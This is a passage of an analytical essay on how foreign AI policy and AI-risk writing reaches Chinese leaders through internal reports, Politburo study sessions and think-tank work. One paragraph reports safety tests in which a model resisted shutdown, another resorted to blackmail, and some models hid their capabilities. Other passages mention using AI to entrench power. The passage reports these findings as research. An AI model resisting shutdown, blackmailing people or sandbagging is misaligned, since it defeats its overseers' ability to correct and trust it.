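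But one of Sun's interviewees, who grew up in the countryside, drew quite different inspiration from Shirer's history, which he found in a bookshop's storeroom around 1968. He was encouraged that Hitler had started with nothing and risen to the top. He wanted confidence, and there is no sign that he learned anything from the book about running a dictatorship.

These stories are easy to overinterpret. Most of the readers were children of officials and intellectuals in Beijing and Shanghai. The political scientist Zhang Ming, who spent the period on a farm in the far north-east, first heard of grey-cover books in the 1980s. Those who remember the books best often became scholars or writers, and they were recalling their youth decades later. They had also lived through the Cultural Revolution, which gave them plenty of reasons to doubt the party before they read Trotsky. The books probably supplied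 words and comparisons for doubts that many of them already had. Even so, several people independently describe changing their minds after reading particular restricted titles, which is much better evidence than exists for any effect on policy.

### Tocqueville and Wang Qishan

In *The Old Regime and the Revolution* (1856), the French writer Alexis de Tocqueville argued that revolutions tend to come when life is improving, especially once a government has begun to reform. The book was freely on sale in China in 2012. That year, the economist Hua Sheng wrote on the microblog Weibo that an "old leader" had recommended it to him. Hua had worked under Wang Qishan, then the vice-premier in charge of finance, and *De Tocqueville in Beijing* (Fewsmith, 2012) reports that everyone assumed the "old leader" was Wang.

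Later accounts of Wang's recommendation are more definite. The Global Anticorruption Blog's *Why Are the Architects of China's Anticorruption Campaign (Mis-)Reading Tocqueville?* says Wang instructed officials to read the book in 2013, when he ran the party's discipline commission. Xiang, in *Chinese leaders in search of a middle path*, says he began that job by recommending it. Wang may well have repeated his advice, but Fewsmith was writing before the party congress of November 2012, at which Wang got the post. *Tocqueville and China's political predicament* (He, 2013) mentions talk of such a recommendation several years earlier. Wang seems never to have endorsed the lists of recommended books that circulate under his name, according to Leipzig University's *Tocqueville in China and the Problem of Social Cohesion* (2020).

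According to Hua, Wang believed that China would not modernise smoothly and that its people had not yet suffered enough. This is the only lesson from the book that anyone attributes directly to Wang. Bloggers disagreed about what the book meant for China. One blamed intellectuals with no experience of government for bringing down the French monarchy. Another concluded that local self-government and free association could prevent a violent collapse. A third feared that reform would only bring collapse sooner. A government could use Tocqueville to justify either silencing its critics or giving them more freedom, so we could not predict a leader's policy just from knowing that he had read the book.

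Some buyers were more interested in Wang than in Tocqueville. A civil servant in a Beijing bookshop told Huang, for *Tocqueville's advice on French revolution captures Chinese leaders' attention*, that he wanted to know what Wang was thinking and what officials were supposed to learn. He Qinglian, a critic of the party, says that people treat leaders' reading habits as a sign of where politics is going, and that Wang's recommendation helped make the book a bestseller.

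No account connects a particular measure to Tocqueville's book. If it did affect policy, the most likely case is the anti-corruption campaign that Wang led from late 2012, because the book describes a privileged class that lost its legitimacy. But Wang had ample reason to act without it. The party had investigated more than 150 officials of ministerial rank for economic crimes since 1999, and protests over land and pollution had shown that the public was angry.

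The books' influence on officials is hard to trace, partly because officials would have been less likely than other readers to acknowledge it. Yang and the young readers of the grey-cover books later described, sometimes with pride, how foreign authors had changed their thinking. An official who took an idea about holding power from Trotsky or Hayek would have had every reason to credit Mao instead. The lack of traceable policies is therefore weaker evidence against official use than it looks, but no confirmed case supports the claim that such books taught the party how to rule.

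## How expert and foreign material reaches senior leaders

The approved readers of the grey-cover books got whole volumes. A Politburo member today is much more likely to read or hear a foreign argument as a few lines in a Chinese author's confidential report, commissioned advice or lecture. Each of these routes favours some kinds of material over others, and an idea can reach leaders without the foreign author's name attached.

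### Internal references and written instructions

An internal reference (*neican*) is a confidential report for officials. Ordinary documents move up the bureaucracy one level at a time, and a cautious superior at any level can stop them. Internal references skip most of those levels. *Formation & functioning of internal reference in six cases*, by the political scientist Wang Shaoguang, traces how they developed and in its title calls them a "highway to the 'heavenly court'". News organisations, universities, think tanks and official advisory bodies can use internal references to reach decision-makers directly.

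Xinhua has long written some stories for officials only, and it also translates foreign news for them. Translation is the most direct way for a foreign text to reach them, since it can keep the author's name and much of the wording. Think tanks and universities more often write reports that recommend a course of action, and these use foreign papers only as evidence for the Chinese author's proposal. An essay on how AI could make a government permanent contains no obvious proposal for Beijing, so an analyst who wanted to use it would have to add one, for instance that China should find out whether any American faction is planning this.

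A leader who likes a report can write a comment on it, called a written instruction (*pishi*). *Written Comment*, a glossary entry by the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese political language, describes how the comment puts the official's authority behind a proposal, which can push other officials to act. The comment also draws attention to the report, which improves its chances with more senior officials.

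A leader's comment on a report also helps its author. According to China Media Project, some universities and think tanks count a comment from a leader at provincial level or above as equal to an article in a core academic journal. This gives scholars a career reason to write reports that leaders will comment on, and the safest choice is a subject that already worries those leaders. Scholars also have a reason to announce their successes. Outsiders mostly learn that a report reached a leader from its author, and nobody publishes a list of the reports that leaders ignored.

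### The chokepoint consortium

One such announcement comes from a group of scholars who worked on "chokepoints", technologies that China depends on and another country could cut off. *Chokepoint Consortium* (Laha, 2023) reconstructs the group's history from grant notices, university web pages and papers.

In April 2019 the National Natural Science Foundation of China, a state research funder, invited bids for a study of how to escape these chokepoints. The arrest of Huawei's chief financial officer in Vancouver the previous December had made the subject urgent, and the US government put the company on a trade blacklist within a month of the call. The foundation's emergency programme, which funds quick analysis for high-level party and government decisions, paid for the study. Six lead scholars, with dozens of researchers under them, had one year to complete it. The general project got 250,000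 yuan and the five narrower ones 160,000. If each of the five received that amount, the whole effort cost about a million yuan, or $145,000.

Zhang Zhihe of Shaanxi Normal University led one of the narrower projects, which studied computer chips in close contact with Chinese chipmakers. According to a summary on a department website at his university, eight senior party officials appraised the project's reports, three of them at the level of a vice-governor of Hubei province, and another report, marked confidential, went to Liu He, then the vice-premier in charge of the economy.

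If the summary is right, work by a business professor outside Beijing got within one step of the premier, but it is much less clear whether it changed anything. Laha thinks it likely that the government was already considering the consortium's ideas and that the scholars only added support. The timing is consistent with his view. Zhang's group recommended platforms to bring together talent from different institutions, but the education ministry had announced a series of such platforms in February 2019, two months before the foundation invited bids. Chen Jin of Tsinghua University, who led the general project, has a slightly better claim to influence. In a paper he co-wrote in 2020, he called for a higher-level body to direct science policy, three years before the party set up its Central Science and Technology Commission. But Chen was one of many people with access to officials, and he may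 simply have guessed correctly where policy was going.

The consortium also drew on foreign material, mostly for its methods. Zhang proposed identifying chokepoints with techniques that American and Japanese forecasters already used, including the Delphi method, in which experts answer structured questionnaires. Another of his papers used a Soviet system for solving engineering problems and examined how Japan gave in to American trade pressure. Liu He could have absorbed much foreign thinking from such a report without seeing a foreign author's name.

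The foundation can also commission work quickly. President Trump announced on 1 June 2017 that the US would leave the Paris climate agreement, and by 23 June the foundation had posted a call for studies of the consequences. No comparable event has yet created official demand for research on AI and entrenched power. If a small group used AI to seize a government, a funded Chinese team could be reading all the English-language literature on the subject within a couple of months.

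### Consultation under Xi

Chen also sits on advisory committees at the education ministry and the Chinese Academy of Engineering, and officials routinely hear from scholars through such committees. This advice may count for less than it used to. The USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, found in *CCP Decision Making and Xi Jinping's Centralization of Authority* (2022) that Xi had moved decisions from government bodies to party ones and consulted less broadly than earlier leaders. When fewer people make decisions, an idea has fewer ways to reach them, but it needs to persuade fewer people if it does.

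Foreigners occasionally speak to the leadership in person. On 13 October 2026 Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier and member of the Politburo's Standing Committee, discussed AI governance with the advisory board of Tsinghua University's business school. The board is chaired by Tim Cook of Apple and includes foreign and Chinese executives, business school deans and scholars. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026) reports that Ding welcomed the board's support for a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, and that the visitors praised China's achievements in AI and said they remained committed to the Chinese market. They may have been franker in the meeting than the article shows, but people with factories and customers in China are unlikely to raise the danger of permanent one-party rule.

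### How a study session works

At a study session, the whole Politburo hears a lecture on one subject and then a speech by the general secretary. The party's Central Policy Research Office chooses the subject, apparently with the general secretary's final approval, and the party's General Office handles the logistics, according to *CCP Politburo Collective Study Sessions* (2021), a briefing published in Singapore. The lecture lasts 80 minutes, questions and discussion take 30, and the chairman closes with 10 minutes of remarks. Preparation can take months and involve many parties, so a lecturer who wanted to discuss an American essay would presumably need all of them to agree.

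It is less clear who picks the lecturer. Under Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, the lecturer's institution usually matched the subject. *Collective Study Sessions of the Politburo*, a briefing from Nottingham, reports that experts from the Academy of Military Sciences gave all but one of the military lectures, and that ministries' research institutes supplied speakers on farming, education and health. Hu's sessions usually had two lecturers, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *The Chinese Politburo Hits the Books*, and took place almost every month. Xi's sessions have one lecturer and take place roughly every six or seven weeks.

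The Singapore briefing also found that Xi cut the number of scholars and brought in more officials. The record since October 2022 is mixed. People's Daily's website lists 24 of the first 25 sessions of the current Politburo. Four of these had speeches by members instead of a lecturer. Of the lecturers at the other 20, eight came from universities, nine came from research institutes or schools belonging to the party, the state or the army, and three were serving officials. None was foreign or worked for a company.

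The Center for Strategic Translation, which translates Chinese political texts, says the party also chooses topics for the sessions partly to signal its priorities to officials across the country. Senior ministry officials study the general secretary's speeches on subjects relevant to their work, and references to the sessions appear in policy documents, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *The CCP's Shifting Priorities*. A topic may therefore reach the Politburo after the leadership has made up its mind. Someone hoping to change policy with a foreign idea would do better to reach, months before the session, the people who draft the general secretary's speech.

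Xinhua usually publishes an account the next day. It gives the subject and the lecturer's name and institution, and includes a nearly identical statement each time that the lecturer explained the issue and made suggestions for work, and that the members listened attentively and held a discussion. The rest is Xi's speech. The text of the lecture, the suggestions and the questions stay secret.

### The sessions on AI

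The Politburo, the State Council, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (the legislature), and the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (an advisory body) have all heard lectures on AI.

| Date | Audience | Subject | Lecturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Legislature's Standing Committee | AI and its social impact | Tan Tieniu, a specialist in computer vision |
| 31 October 2018 | Politburo | AI | Gao Wen, Peking University |
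| 26 April 2024 | Legislature's Standing Committee | AI and intelligent computing | Sun Ninghui, Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| 25 April 2025 | Politburo | Development and supervision of AI | Zheng Nanning, Xi'an Jiaotong University |
| 30 January 2026 | Politburo | Future industries | Yu Xiaohui, China Academy of Information and Communications Technology |
| 11 February 2026 | State Council | AI development | Zhou Bowen, Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory |
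| 1 June 2026 | Consultative Conference | The "intelligent economy" | Wong Kam-fai, Chinese University of Hong Kong |

The Politburo held its first AI session a year after the government published its long-term AI plan, and its second six and a half years after the first. At the first session, Xi called for the "healthy development" of AI, and he already wanted it to be safe, reliable and controllable.

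Zheng Nanning, who gave the second lecture, co-founded an AI and robotics institute in 1986, which Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study* calls the first of its kind in China. He also started a well-known competition for self-driving cars. What he told the Politburo is unknown. What Xi said afterwards is in Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), which CSET translated:

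- On self-reliance, Xi said China must face its gaps head-on, concentrate on mastering advanced chips and basic software, and build AI hardware and software under its own control.
- On applications, he counted abundant data, a complete industrial system, many places to use AI and a huge market as China's advantages. Companies should lead innovation, and AI should upgrade old industries as well as create new ones.
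- On law, he asked officials to speed up work on laws, regulations, standards for applications and ethical rules.
- On risk, he said AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

He closed with international cooperation, calling AI a potential "international public good" and promising help to developing countries.

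The Politburo's January 2026 study session covered AI only as one of several "future industries". *Politburo gets marching orders for building "future industries"* (2026), by Trivium China, a firm that analyses Chinese policy for clients, lists nuclear fusion, quantum computing, biomanufacturing and AI in physical machines as examples. The lecturer, Yu Xiaohui, works at a research academy for information and communications technology. In CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026), a translation of Xinhua's account, Xi asks for better strategic foresight about frontier technology and tells officials at every level to study frontier science. Such an order creates demand for digests of foreign work, but mostly on technology and industry.

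Twelve days later Premier Li Qiang held a State Council session on AI. Ding Xuexiang also took part, eight months before he met Tim Cook's board. Zhou Bowen's laboratory trains large language models and publishes research on their dangers, so he is closer than Zheng to the debates that Western writers on AI risk take part in, but it is unclear whether he passed any of them on. In Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for comprehensive push in AI innovation, application* (2026), Li talks about large-scale commercial use and about coordinating data, computing power and electricity, and mentions governance only briefly.

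Later meetings have moved away from AI risk. The Politburo's 25th session, in April 2026, was on disaster prevention, and its 27th, on 30 July, was on modernising the armed forces (CSIS, 2026). The June lecture at the Consultative Conference was on AI, but the CPPCC (2026) describes it as popular science, and the lecture's audience advises the leadership but does not make decisions.

The Politburo devotes more of its study sessions to technology than it used to. Trivium China counted about 15 per cent of sessions between 2018 and 2023 as being about technology, and roughly a quarter of the current Politburo's sessions up to January 2026. The People's Daily lists 23 sessions for the latter period, of which five (22 per cent) have titles that are plainly about technology: basic research, new energy, AI, the governance of online content and future industries. One more would bring the share to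 Trivium's figure. With so few sessions, the rise from 15 per cent amounts to about two extra sessions.

### What specialists made of the April 2025 session

DigiChina, a Stanford project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy, asked specialists for its *Forum* what was new in Xi's remarks. They disagreed, partly because they were all interpreting the same short text, about a page of official prose.

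Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw a real change on risk. He called the phrase "unprecedented risks and challenges" Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns so far, and expected regulation to follow soon. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, thought Xi had emphasised China's existing position on safety more strongly but had not changed it. They agreed that the leadership had never before called the risks unprecedented, and thought it unusual for such a document to give safety a whole paragraph. But they pointed out that ethics guidelines from 2021 and an emergency plan revised in February 2025 already contained similar mechanisms, and they doubted that the speech would speed up work the standards bodies had already scheduled.

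Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how little had changed since 2018. Language models, agents and AGI do not appear in Xinhua's account. She took the choice of Zheng, who made his name in computer vision and pattern recognition, as a further sign that the Politburo had no special interest in recent developments. The choice of Zheng is good evidence, because the party had many younger specialists to choose from. The missing terms are weaker evidence because, as Toner noted, the leaders might avoid these subjects only in front of an outside audience.

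The contributors also differed over the race to AGI. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, concluded that Beijing thinks it can win by putting AI to use across the economy and isn't chasing AGI. Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute thought policymakers tacitly support AGI, provided it is useful and has basic safety mechanisms. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society thought Xi was responding to American chip controls, as Chinese leaders increasingly sensed that the United States meant to reach AGI first and use it to gain a decisive advantage. If Triolo is right, the fear behind Hadshar's scramble had already reached the Politburo by early 2025. American chip policy is enough to explain that fear, and any paper on lock-in would add to an existing suspicion.

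Singer makes the only claim in the forum that a particular outside text influenced Xi's language. He traces the idea of AI as a "global public good" to documents such as the 2024 Venice Statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The wording is similar, but Xi had promised in 2020 to make Chinese Covid vaccines a global public good, so his speechwriters probably didn't need the Venice Statement to find the phrase. The scientists also applied the phrase to AI *safety*, while Xi applied it to AI itself and immediately went on to talk about helping poorer countries. If the phrase did come from the Venice Statement, a Chinese scientist who took part is more likely to have passed it on than someone who collects foreign documents.

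### Why silence proves so little

No published account of these sessions mentions a Western essay on AI risk, but that is only weak evidence that the leaders never hear of such essays, because Xinhua's accounts would look the same either way. Suppose that Xinhua would name a foreign text in only one account out of fifty, even after a lecturer had spent half an hour on it. Someone who thought there was a 50 per cent chance that Zheng had discussed such an essay should then lower the estimate to 49.5 per cent after finding no mention of one. Xinhua could easily name foreign texts even less often than that, since it doesn't report what any lecturer says.

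The leadership keeps quiet about what its lecturers say even on disaster relief and employment, so its silence about a paper on permanent rule would not be a sign of hidden interest.

Internal references are even harder to study. Outsiders usually see at most a line like the one on Zhang's university website, which gives the readers' rank but nothing from the report. A scholar would also have less reason to advertise a report on how rulers entrench themselves than one on computer chips, so successful reports on this subject are probably the least likely to become known.

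The lectures to the legislature are the nearest available substitute because the full texts of some are public. *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (Tan, 2018) is a complete English translation of one. Sun Ninghui's 2024 lecture is also online, and The Diplomat's *Chinese Leadership's In-House Lecture Offers Valuable Insights into China's AI Strategy* (2024) summarises its theme as using AI to develop the real economy and overcome American restrictions. Sun wanted China to emphasise industries such as electric cars, batteries and high-speed rail more. Legislators had a practical reason to listen because they were considering an AI law, though Geopolitechs' *China's top lawmakers had a lecture* describes them as proceeding cautiously while the economy was weak.

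Xi's speech to the Politburo a year later had much the same priorities as Sun's lecture, which suggests that lecturers stay close to what the leadership already wants to hear. A Politburo lecturer may be blunter because he knows his text will stay secret, but he also has reason to be careful, since his audience decides his institution's future.

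## How foreign AI policy reports have been used in Chinese policy

The leadership keeps study-session lectures secret, but Chinese policy institutes publish much of their work on AI, often citing foreign sources in footnotes. The American analyst Gregory Allen wrote *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019) for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In it, he wrote that Chinese government organisations "routinely translate, disseminate, and analyze" reports on AI by the American government and American think tanks.

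Allen made four trips to China in the second half of 2018 for diplomatic, military and business conferences. He spoke to foreign ministry officials, heads of military AI research, think tank scholars and company executives, and found that they knew American AI policy well. He also read Chinese government reports on AI, which he said often cited American national security think tanks. His one example is a September 2018 white paper on AI security, which has a section summarising a Harvard report he co-wrote. The Harvard report came out in July 2017, so it reached a Chinese government think tank within fourteen months.

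Allen's example is solid, but "routinely" is an impression, since he doesn't count the translations or say who received them. Chinese officials who attend security conferences with foreigners probably know American reports better than their colleagues do. Allen was also urging the US government to translate Chinese documents just as diligently, which gave him a reason to stress how well China did it. Later Chinese publications support his account of translation and analysis but reveal much less about who read the results.

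### The institutions that read foreign reports

A few institutions do much of the public work on AI policy:

- The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) belongs to the industry ministry and wrote the white paper that summarised Allen. It also leads an industry alliance that tests and certifies AI products.
- TC260 is a committee that writes many of China's technical standards for AI. With the national computer emergency centre, it published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and a second version a year later. Both bodies come under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator.
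- Tsinghua University has an Institute for AI International Governance, whose dean is Xue Lan. In 2018 he presented a Tsinghua study that ranked China first in the world for AI papers, patents and venture capital, and second for companies and talent.
- Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI jointly published a framework in July 2025 for managing the risks of frontier models, meaning the most capable ones.
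- CICIR, the Ministry of State Security's think tank, plays no part in the cases below, but it can write for officials without publishing.

Some of the people involved can read foreign reports without a translation. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes Xue (an outside adviser to the State Council), former vice foreign minister Fu Ying and computer scientist Andrew Yao as policy entrepreneurs who took part in the international debate on frontier AI risks. Any of them could pass a foreign argument to officials in conversation, which would leave no Chinese document.

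By 2017, some of the reading already went beyond industrial policy. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) includes translated parts of a book by scholars from CAICT and the research institute of Tencent, the company behind WeChat. One chapter surveys the AI strategies of the United States, the European Union, Japan and Britain. Another discusses the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, which came out of a conference in California that year. Under one of these principles, the power that comes from controlling highly advanced AI should not subvert the civic processes on which a society depends. Ding doesn't say whether the book dwells on this principle, but its writers had access to a short warning about AI and political power eight years before Forethought published on lock-in.

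### The American reports of 2016 and the Chinese plan of 2017

In late 2016 the Obama administration published three reports on AI. The following July, China's State Council issued its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Two months later, *China Is Using America's Own Plan to Dominate the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Allen and Kania, 2017), an article in Foreign Policy, called the Chinese agenda "strikingly similar" to the American one.

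Allen and Kania list four aims shared by the American and Chinese policies: more long-term research funding, cooperation between companies and government, training of specialists, and measures against AI's risks and social disruption. They say that many specific details are also similar and describe the Chinese policies as "practically cribbed from the United States", but they quote no matching passage. They were also making an argument about US policy, at a time when the Trump administration was cutting AI research funds that its predecessor had wanted to increase.

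Almost any government that took AI seriously would have adopted those four aims. The Chinese government had also begun planning for AI before the first American report came out:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2006 | A State Council science plan launches 16 large state-funded projects and stresses home-grown innovation |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo, a program made by Google DeepMind, beats the Go champion Lee Sedol |
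| April 2016 | Three Chinese agencies issue a plan for the robotics industry |
| May 2016 | Four Chinese agencies issue a three-year plan for AI |
| October 2016 | The White House publishes the first of its three reports |
| February 2017 | China adds "AI 2.0" to a new list of large state-funded projects |
| July 2017 | The State Council issues the national AI plan |

Ding traces much of the 2017 plan to the 2006 science plan, including state support and the emphasis on home-grown innovation. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, Rogier Creemers likewise calls the plan a legacy of central planning. Two professors who advised on the plan said AlphaGo's victory was a "Sputnik moment" that made officials reconsider their strategy at once. Ding reports no similar statements about the White House documents.

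Even so, the drafters very probably knew the American reports. The plan's opening says that the major developed countries treat AI as a major strategy for competitiveness and security. The Tencent and CAICT scholars wrote that the United States had issued more AI strategies and policy reports than any other country, and that China had followed it and Canada in releasing a national strategy. They did not say that China had followed either country in the strategy's contents.

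The comparison has since been repeated more widely than the evidence supports. A press article that CNAS (2018) posted called the plan "remarkably similar" to the Obama reports, and Ding cites Allen and Kania when he mentions the similarity. Ding thinks it reasonable to suppose that American strategy partly inspired the plan, but he warns against "mirror-imaging", the assumption that another government reacts to events as one's own would.

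The Chinese plan also contains elements that did not come from Washington. It sets output targets for the core AI industry, rising from 150 billion yuan in 2020 to 1 trillion in 2030, while the White House reports set none. It also says that AI will play an "irreplaceable" part in maintaining social stability, an aim that came from the party and is the one that most concerns people who write about lock-in.

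### What the army took from the Pentagon

In 2014 the Pentagon announced its "Third Offset", a programme for regaining a military lead through new technology. Chinese defence analysts followed it closely. According to Ding, the Chinese military responded by changing its modernisation plans to invest more in AI. In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a study based on open Chinese sources, Kania agrees that "careful analysis of U.S. military initiatives" shaped the Chinese military's early thinking on AI in war.

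If Ding is right, an American announcement changed how a Chinese institution spent its money. No one has shown that the White House reports had as much effect. But the Pentagon was announcing its own programme, and an army has to respond to what a rival is doing. A researcher's paper about what a government might do gives military leaders much less reason to move funds, unless they mistake it for a government plan.

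The PLA's vocabulary is mostly its own. Its main term for future warfare is "intelligentised" (*zhinenghua*), the stage after "informatised" warfare, which relies on information technology. Kania finds one word with a clear foreign history, "singularity". Some PLA thinkers expect a singularity on the battlefield, when combat becomes too fast for human decisions. Western futurists had long used the word for the point at which machine progress outruns human understanding. The PLA can therefore pick up terms from speculative writing about AI, though Kania doesn't show that anyone changed a weapons programme because of it.

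The army also studied AlphaGo's victory. In April 2016, thinkers from the Academy of Military Science and the Central Military Commission attended a workshop on what the match meant for command. That August, the commission's joint operations centre published an article saying that the victory showed AI's "enormous potential" in command and decision-making. The army did not need a translated policy paper to learn about the match, because it had been world news.

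Kania had good reason to expect the PLA to diverge from the American approach. The PLA measures itself against the US military because it regards the United States as a powerful adversary, and it looks for weak points to attack. It might, for example, use swarms of drones to overwhelm the defences of aircraft carriers. A Chinese think tank scholar told Allen that the Americans would probably spend too much on upgrading mature systems and too little on the technologies that threaten them. An officer who studies American concepts in order to defeat them has little reason to copy them.

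Kania notes that the PLA had no formal AI strategy in 2017 and that its officers probably disagreed. Her account is nine years old, but the Academy of Military Science's 2024 patent application for news-briefing software suggests that the PLA still wants foreign material.

### How American debates entered two Chinese regulations

In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment worked backwards from the final texts of two Chinese regulations to find where their terms and requirements came from. The first, from 2021, covers algorithms that recommend content to users, and the second, from 2022, covers "deep synthesis", meaning text, images, sound and video that AI generates or alters. Sheehan found that both regulations began as responses to problems within China. One involved Toutiao, a popular news app that let software choose the headlines and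 whose founder said it needed no editor-in-chief. The party objected, having decided for decades what Chinese people saw on the front page.

Foreign ideas came in later, during debate over what the rules should contain. The CAC has power over online content but limited expertise in AI, so it consults widely. More than a hundred experts may advise on one regulation, and some of them draft parts of it.

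The word "deepfake" began in late 2017 as the name of a user on the American website Reddit who put celebrities' faces into pornographic films. China had its own scandal in February 2019, when someone swapped one actress's face for another's in a clip from a 1994 television series. Almost every early article on deepfakes in Chinese state media cited American research, including a Pentagon project to detect fake videos and an explainer by the Carnegie Endowment. In December 2020 the party's Central Committee called for legislation on several internet problems, including *shendu weizao*, a literal translation of "deepfake". The policy owed less to foreign sources than the wording did, because the legislature had proposed a ban on faking a person's likeness within two months of the Chinese scandal.

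Tencent, which had plans for AI-generated media, disliked the word "deepfake". In May 2020 its research institute called the word an amateur and unscientific name for the whole field and proposed "deep synthesis" instead. The institute also reviewed American and European bills on deepfakes and urged governments not to rush to regulate. Less than two years later, the CAC used Tencent's term in its draft, along with Tencent's much broader definition, which the company may have regretted. Sheehan could not establish how the term got into the draft.

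The rules protecting delivery workers are linked less directly to foreign writing. The American anthropologist Nick Seaver developed the idea of "algorithms as culture", and Chinese sociologists who studied couriers cited work like his. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* used the sociologists' research in an article on couriers who ran red lights to meet deadlines set by an algorithm. The article caused an outcry, and within a year the draft regulation required companies to protect such workers. Advisers on the regulation told Sheehan that the article and the outcry had prompted this. The couriers would very likely have been protected even if Seaver had never written.

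Sheehan's best example of a policy tool that China may have borrowed is the algorithm registry, in which companies must file details of algorithms that can influence public opinion. During the CAC's consultations, one expert pointed to a new directory of the algorithms that New York City's agencies use. Like the public part of the Chinese registry, the directory gives a basic description of each algorithm and sometimes of its training data. Sheehan treats New York as only a possible model, because a Chinese legal scholar, Liu Deliang, had called for a registry in 2016, before New York had its directory. Chinese authorities also already kept registers of many other things, including construction projects and the colours of cars.

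If the CAC did borrow from New York, it reversed the purpose. New York's directory helps citizens monitor their government, while China's covers private companies and gives the state far more information than the public. A government can adopt the kind of transparency measure that 80,000 Hours favours and exempt itself from it.

Allen's only example was his own report, and one of Sheehan's examples was a video by his own employer. Researchers presumably recognise their own institutions' work most easily, so there may be many more uncounted citations of less familiar authors.

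### What CAICT's footnotes show

Two recent reports by CAICT, a government think tank, show in more detail how it uses foreign work. The first, *人工智能风险治理报告* ("AI Risk Governance Report"), came out in December 2024 and says that it draws on international experience. It cites the US standards agency NIST, the OECD, Stanford University, the Brookings Institution and the interim version of the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit in Britain.

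CAICT's footnote for that review leads to a Chinese executive summary on the British government's website, translated by the publisher itself. Its footnote for a *Science* article on managing extreme AI risks leads to a Tencent news page. CAICT relays the article's warnings about injustice, social instability, automated warfare and crime, but not the English original's warnings about mass manipulation and pervasive surveillance, which are the closest to lock-in analysis. CAICT's summary is only one sentence, so it had to leave something out, and the news page may already have done so.

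The second report, CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* ("AI Safety Governance Research Report", January 2026), shows how much foreign safety research now reaches Chinese policy writing. It describes a test by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted being shut down in 7 of 100 runs, and one by Anthropic in which Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 84 per cent of trials. It also covers foreign methods for detecting models that hide what they can do, such as disguising a test as an ordinary task.

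Some of this reading was careless. CAICT cites the second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for dangerous capabilities, published in April 2025, but describes the first. It lists persuasion among four risk categories and says that only models rated medium or below may be released, both of which OpenAI dropped in the second version. The footnote leads to the second version, so whoever wrote the passage either didn't read it or relied on an older summary, and a citation can be evidence of little more than that an institution knew a document existed.

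CAICT covers the US AI Action Plan of July 2025 in one sentence, saying that the White House made more than ninety proposals to speed up AI innovation. It doesn't mention the plan's section on diplomacy and security, which calls for tighter export controls and for countering Chinese influence in international bodies. CAICT's staff almost certainly knew about this section, but they were writing for Chinese companies about safety, and any serious analysis of American intentions probably went to officials in another form.

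Foreign reports can now reach Chinese readers quickly. The International AI Safety Report 2026 appeared in February 2026. Liu and Yuan (2026), research assistants at an AI governance centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, published a digest of it, *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report*, on 24 February. The digest is available in English, so it may be partly for foreign readers.

### Foreign risk concepts in the 2025 safety framework

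The second version of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework is the most authoritative Chinese policy document to include risks that resemble those in Western writing. It isn't binding, but TC260 quickly turns such frameworks into technical standards, and it released a plan for standards based on the first version within four months. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found that the second version contains much more on catastrophic risks than the 2024 version. It warns that terrorists could use AI to obtain knowledge about weapons of mass destruction. To guard against loss of control over AI, it proposes "circuit breakers" for extreme situations and states that humans must keep the final say.

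Chinese officials and experts present the framework as part of an international trend. An official quoted in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* said the framework aligned with global trends in AI development. An expert told China Daily (2025) that it brought China closer to international norms and responded to "consensus concepts such as trustworthy AI". Both acknowledge foreign influence in general but name no specific document, and Sheehan and Singer don't trace the framework to one.

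The wording is mixed evidence of foreign influence. Western safety researchers usually group chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. In the passage that Sheehan and Singer quote, the framework refers to "nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons", the categories that China's export-control lists have long used. The drafters may have taken the concern from abroad but described it in Chinese bureaucratic terms. "Loss of control" is closer to Western usage. CAICT had discussed it in December 2024, between the two versions of the framework, citing the British summit's declaration and the interim safety report. The idea could plausibly have passed from those documents through CAICT to TC260, though Chinese scientists such as Yao had been discussing the same risk with Western colleagues and could have introduced it directly.

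The party also has its own reasons to worry about AI that escapes human control, since such AI would escape the party's control too. Foreign warnings are easier to adopt when they match a worry the party already has. None of the new risks Sheehan and Singer describe involves a government using AI to stay in power permanently.

### Four uses of foreign reports

The best-documented use is benchmarking, or comparing China's position and policies with those of other countries, because Chinese authors do it openly. Both CAICT reports cover the European Union, the United States, Britain and Singapore before China. Benchmarking is also politically safe, because an author can describe a foreign policy at length without recommending it.

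Chinese institutions also cite foreign reports to support arguments they are already making at home. In its 2024 report, CAICT argued for giving industry a larger role in governing AI. It cited a Brookings report on companies that adapt other firms' models without fully understanding them, and concluded that industry was well placed to coordinate everyone involved. CAICT leads the industry alliance that would do much of this coordinating. The evidence for this use is good because the citation and CAICT's interest are both public, though CAICT may also believe its conclusion.

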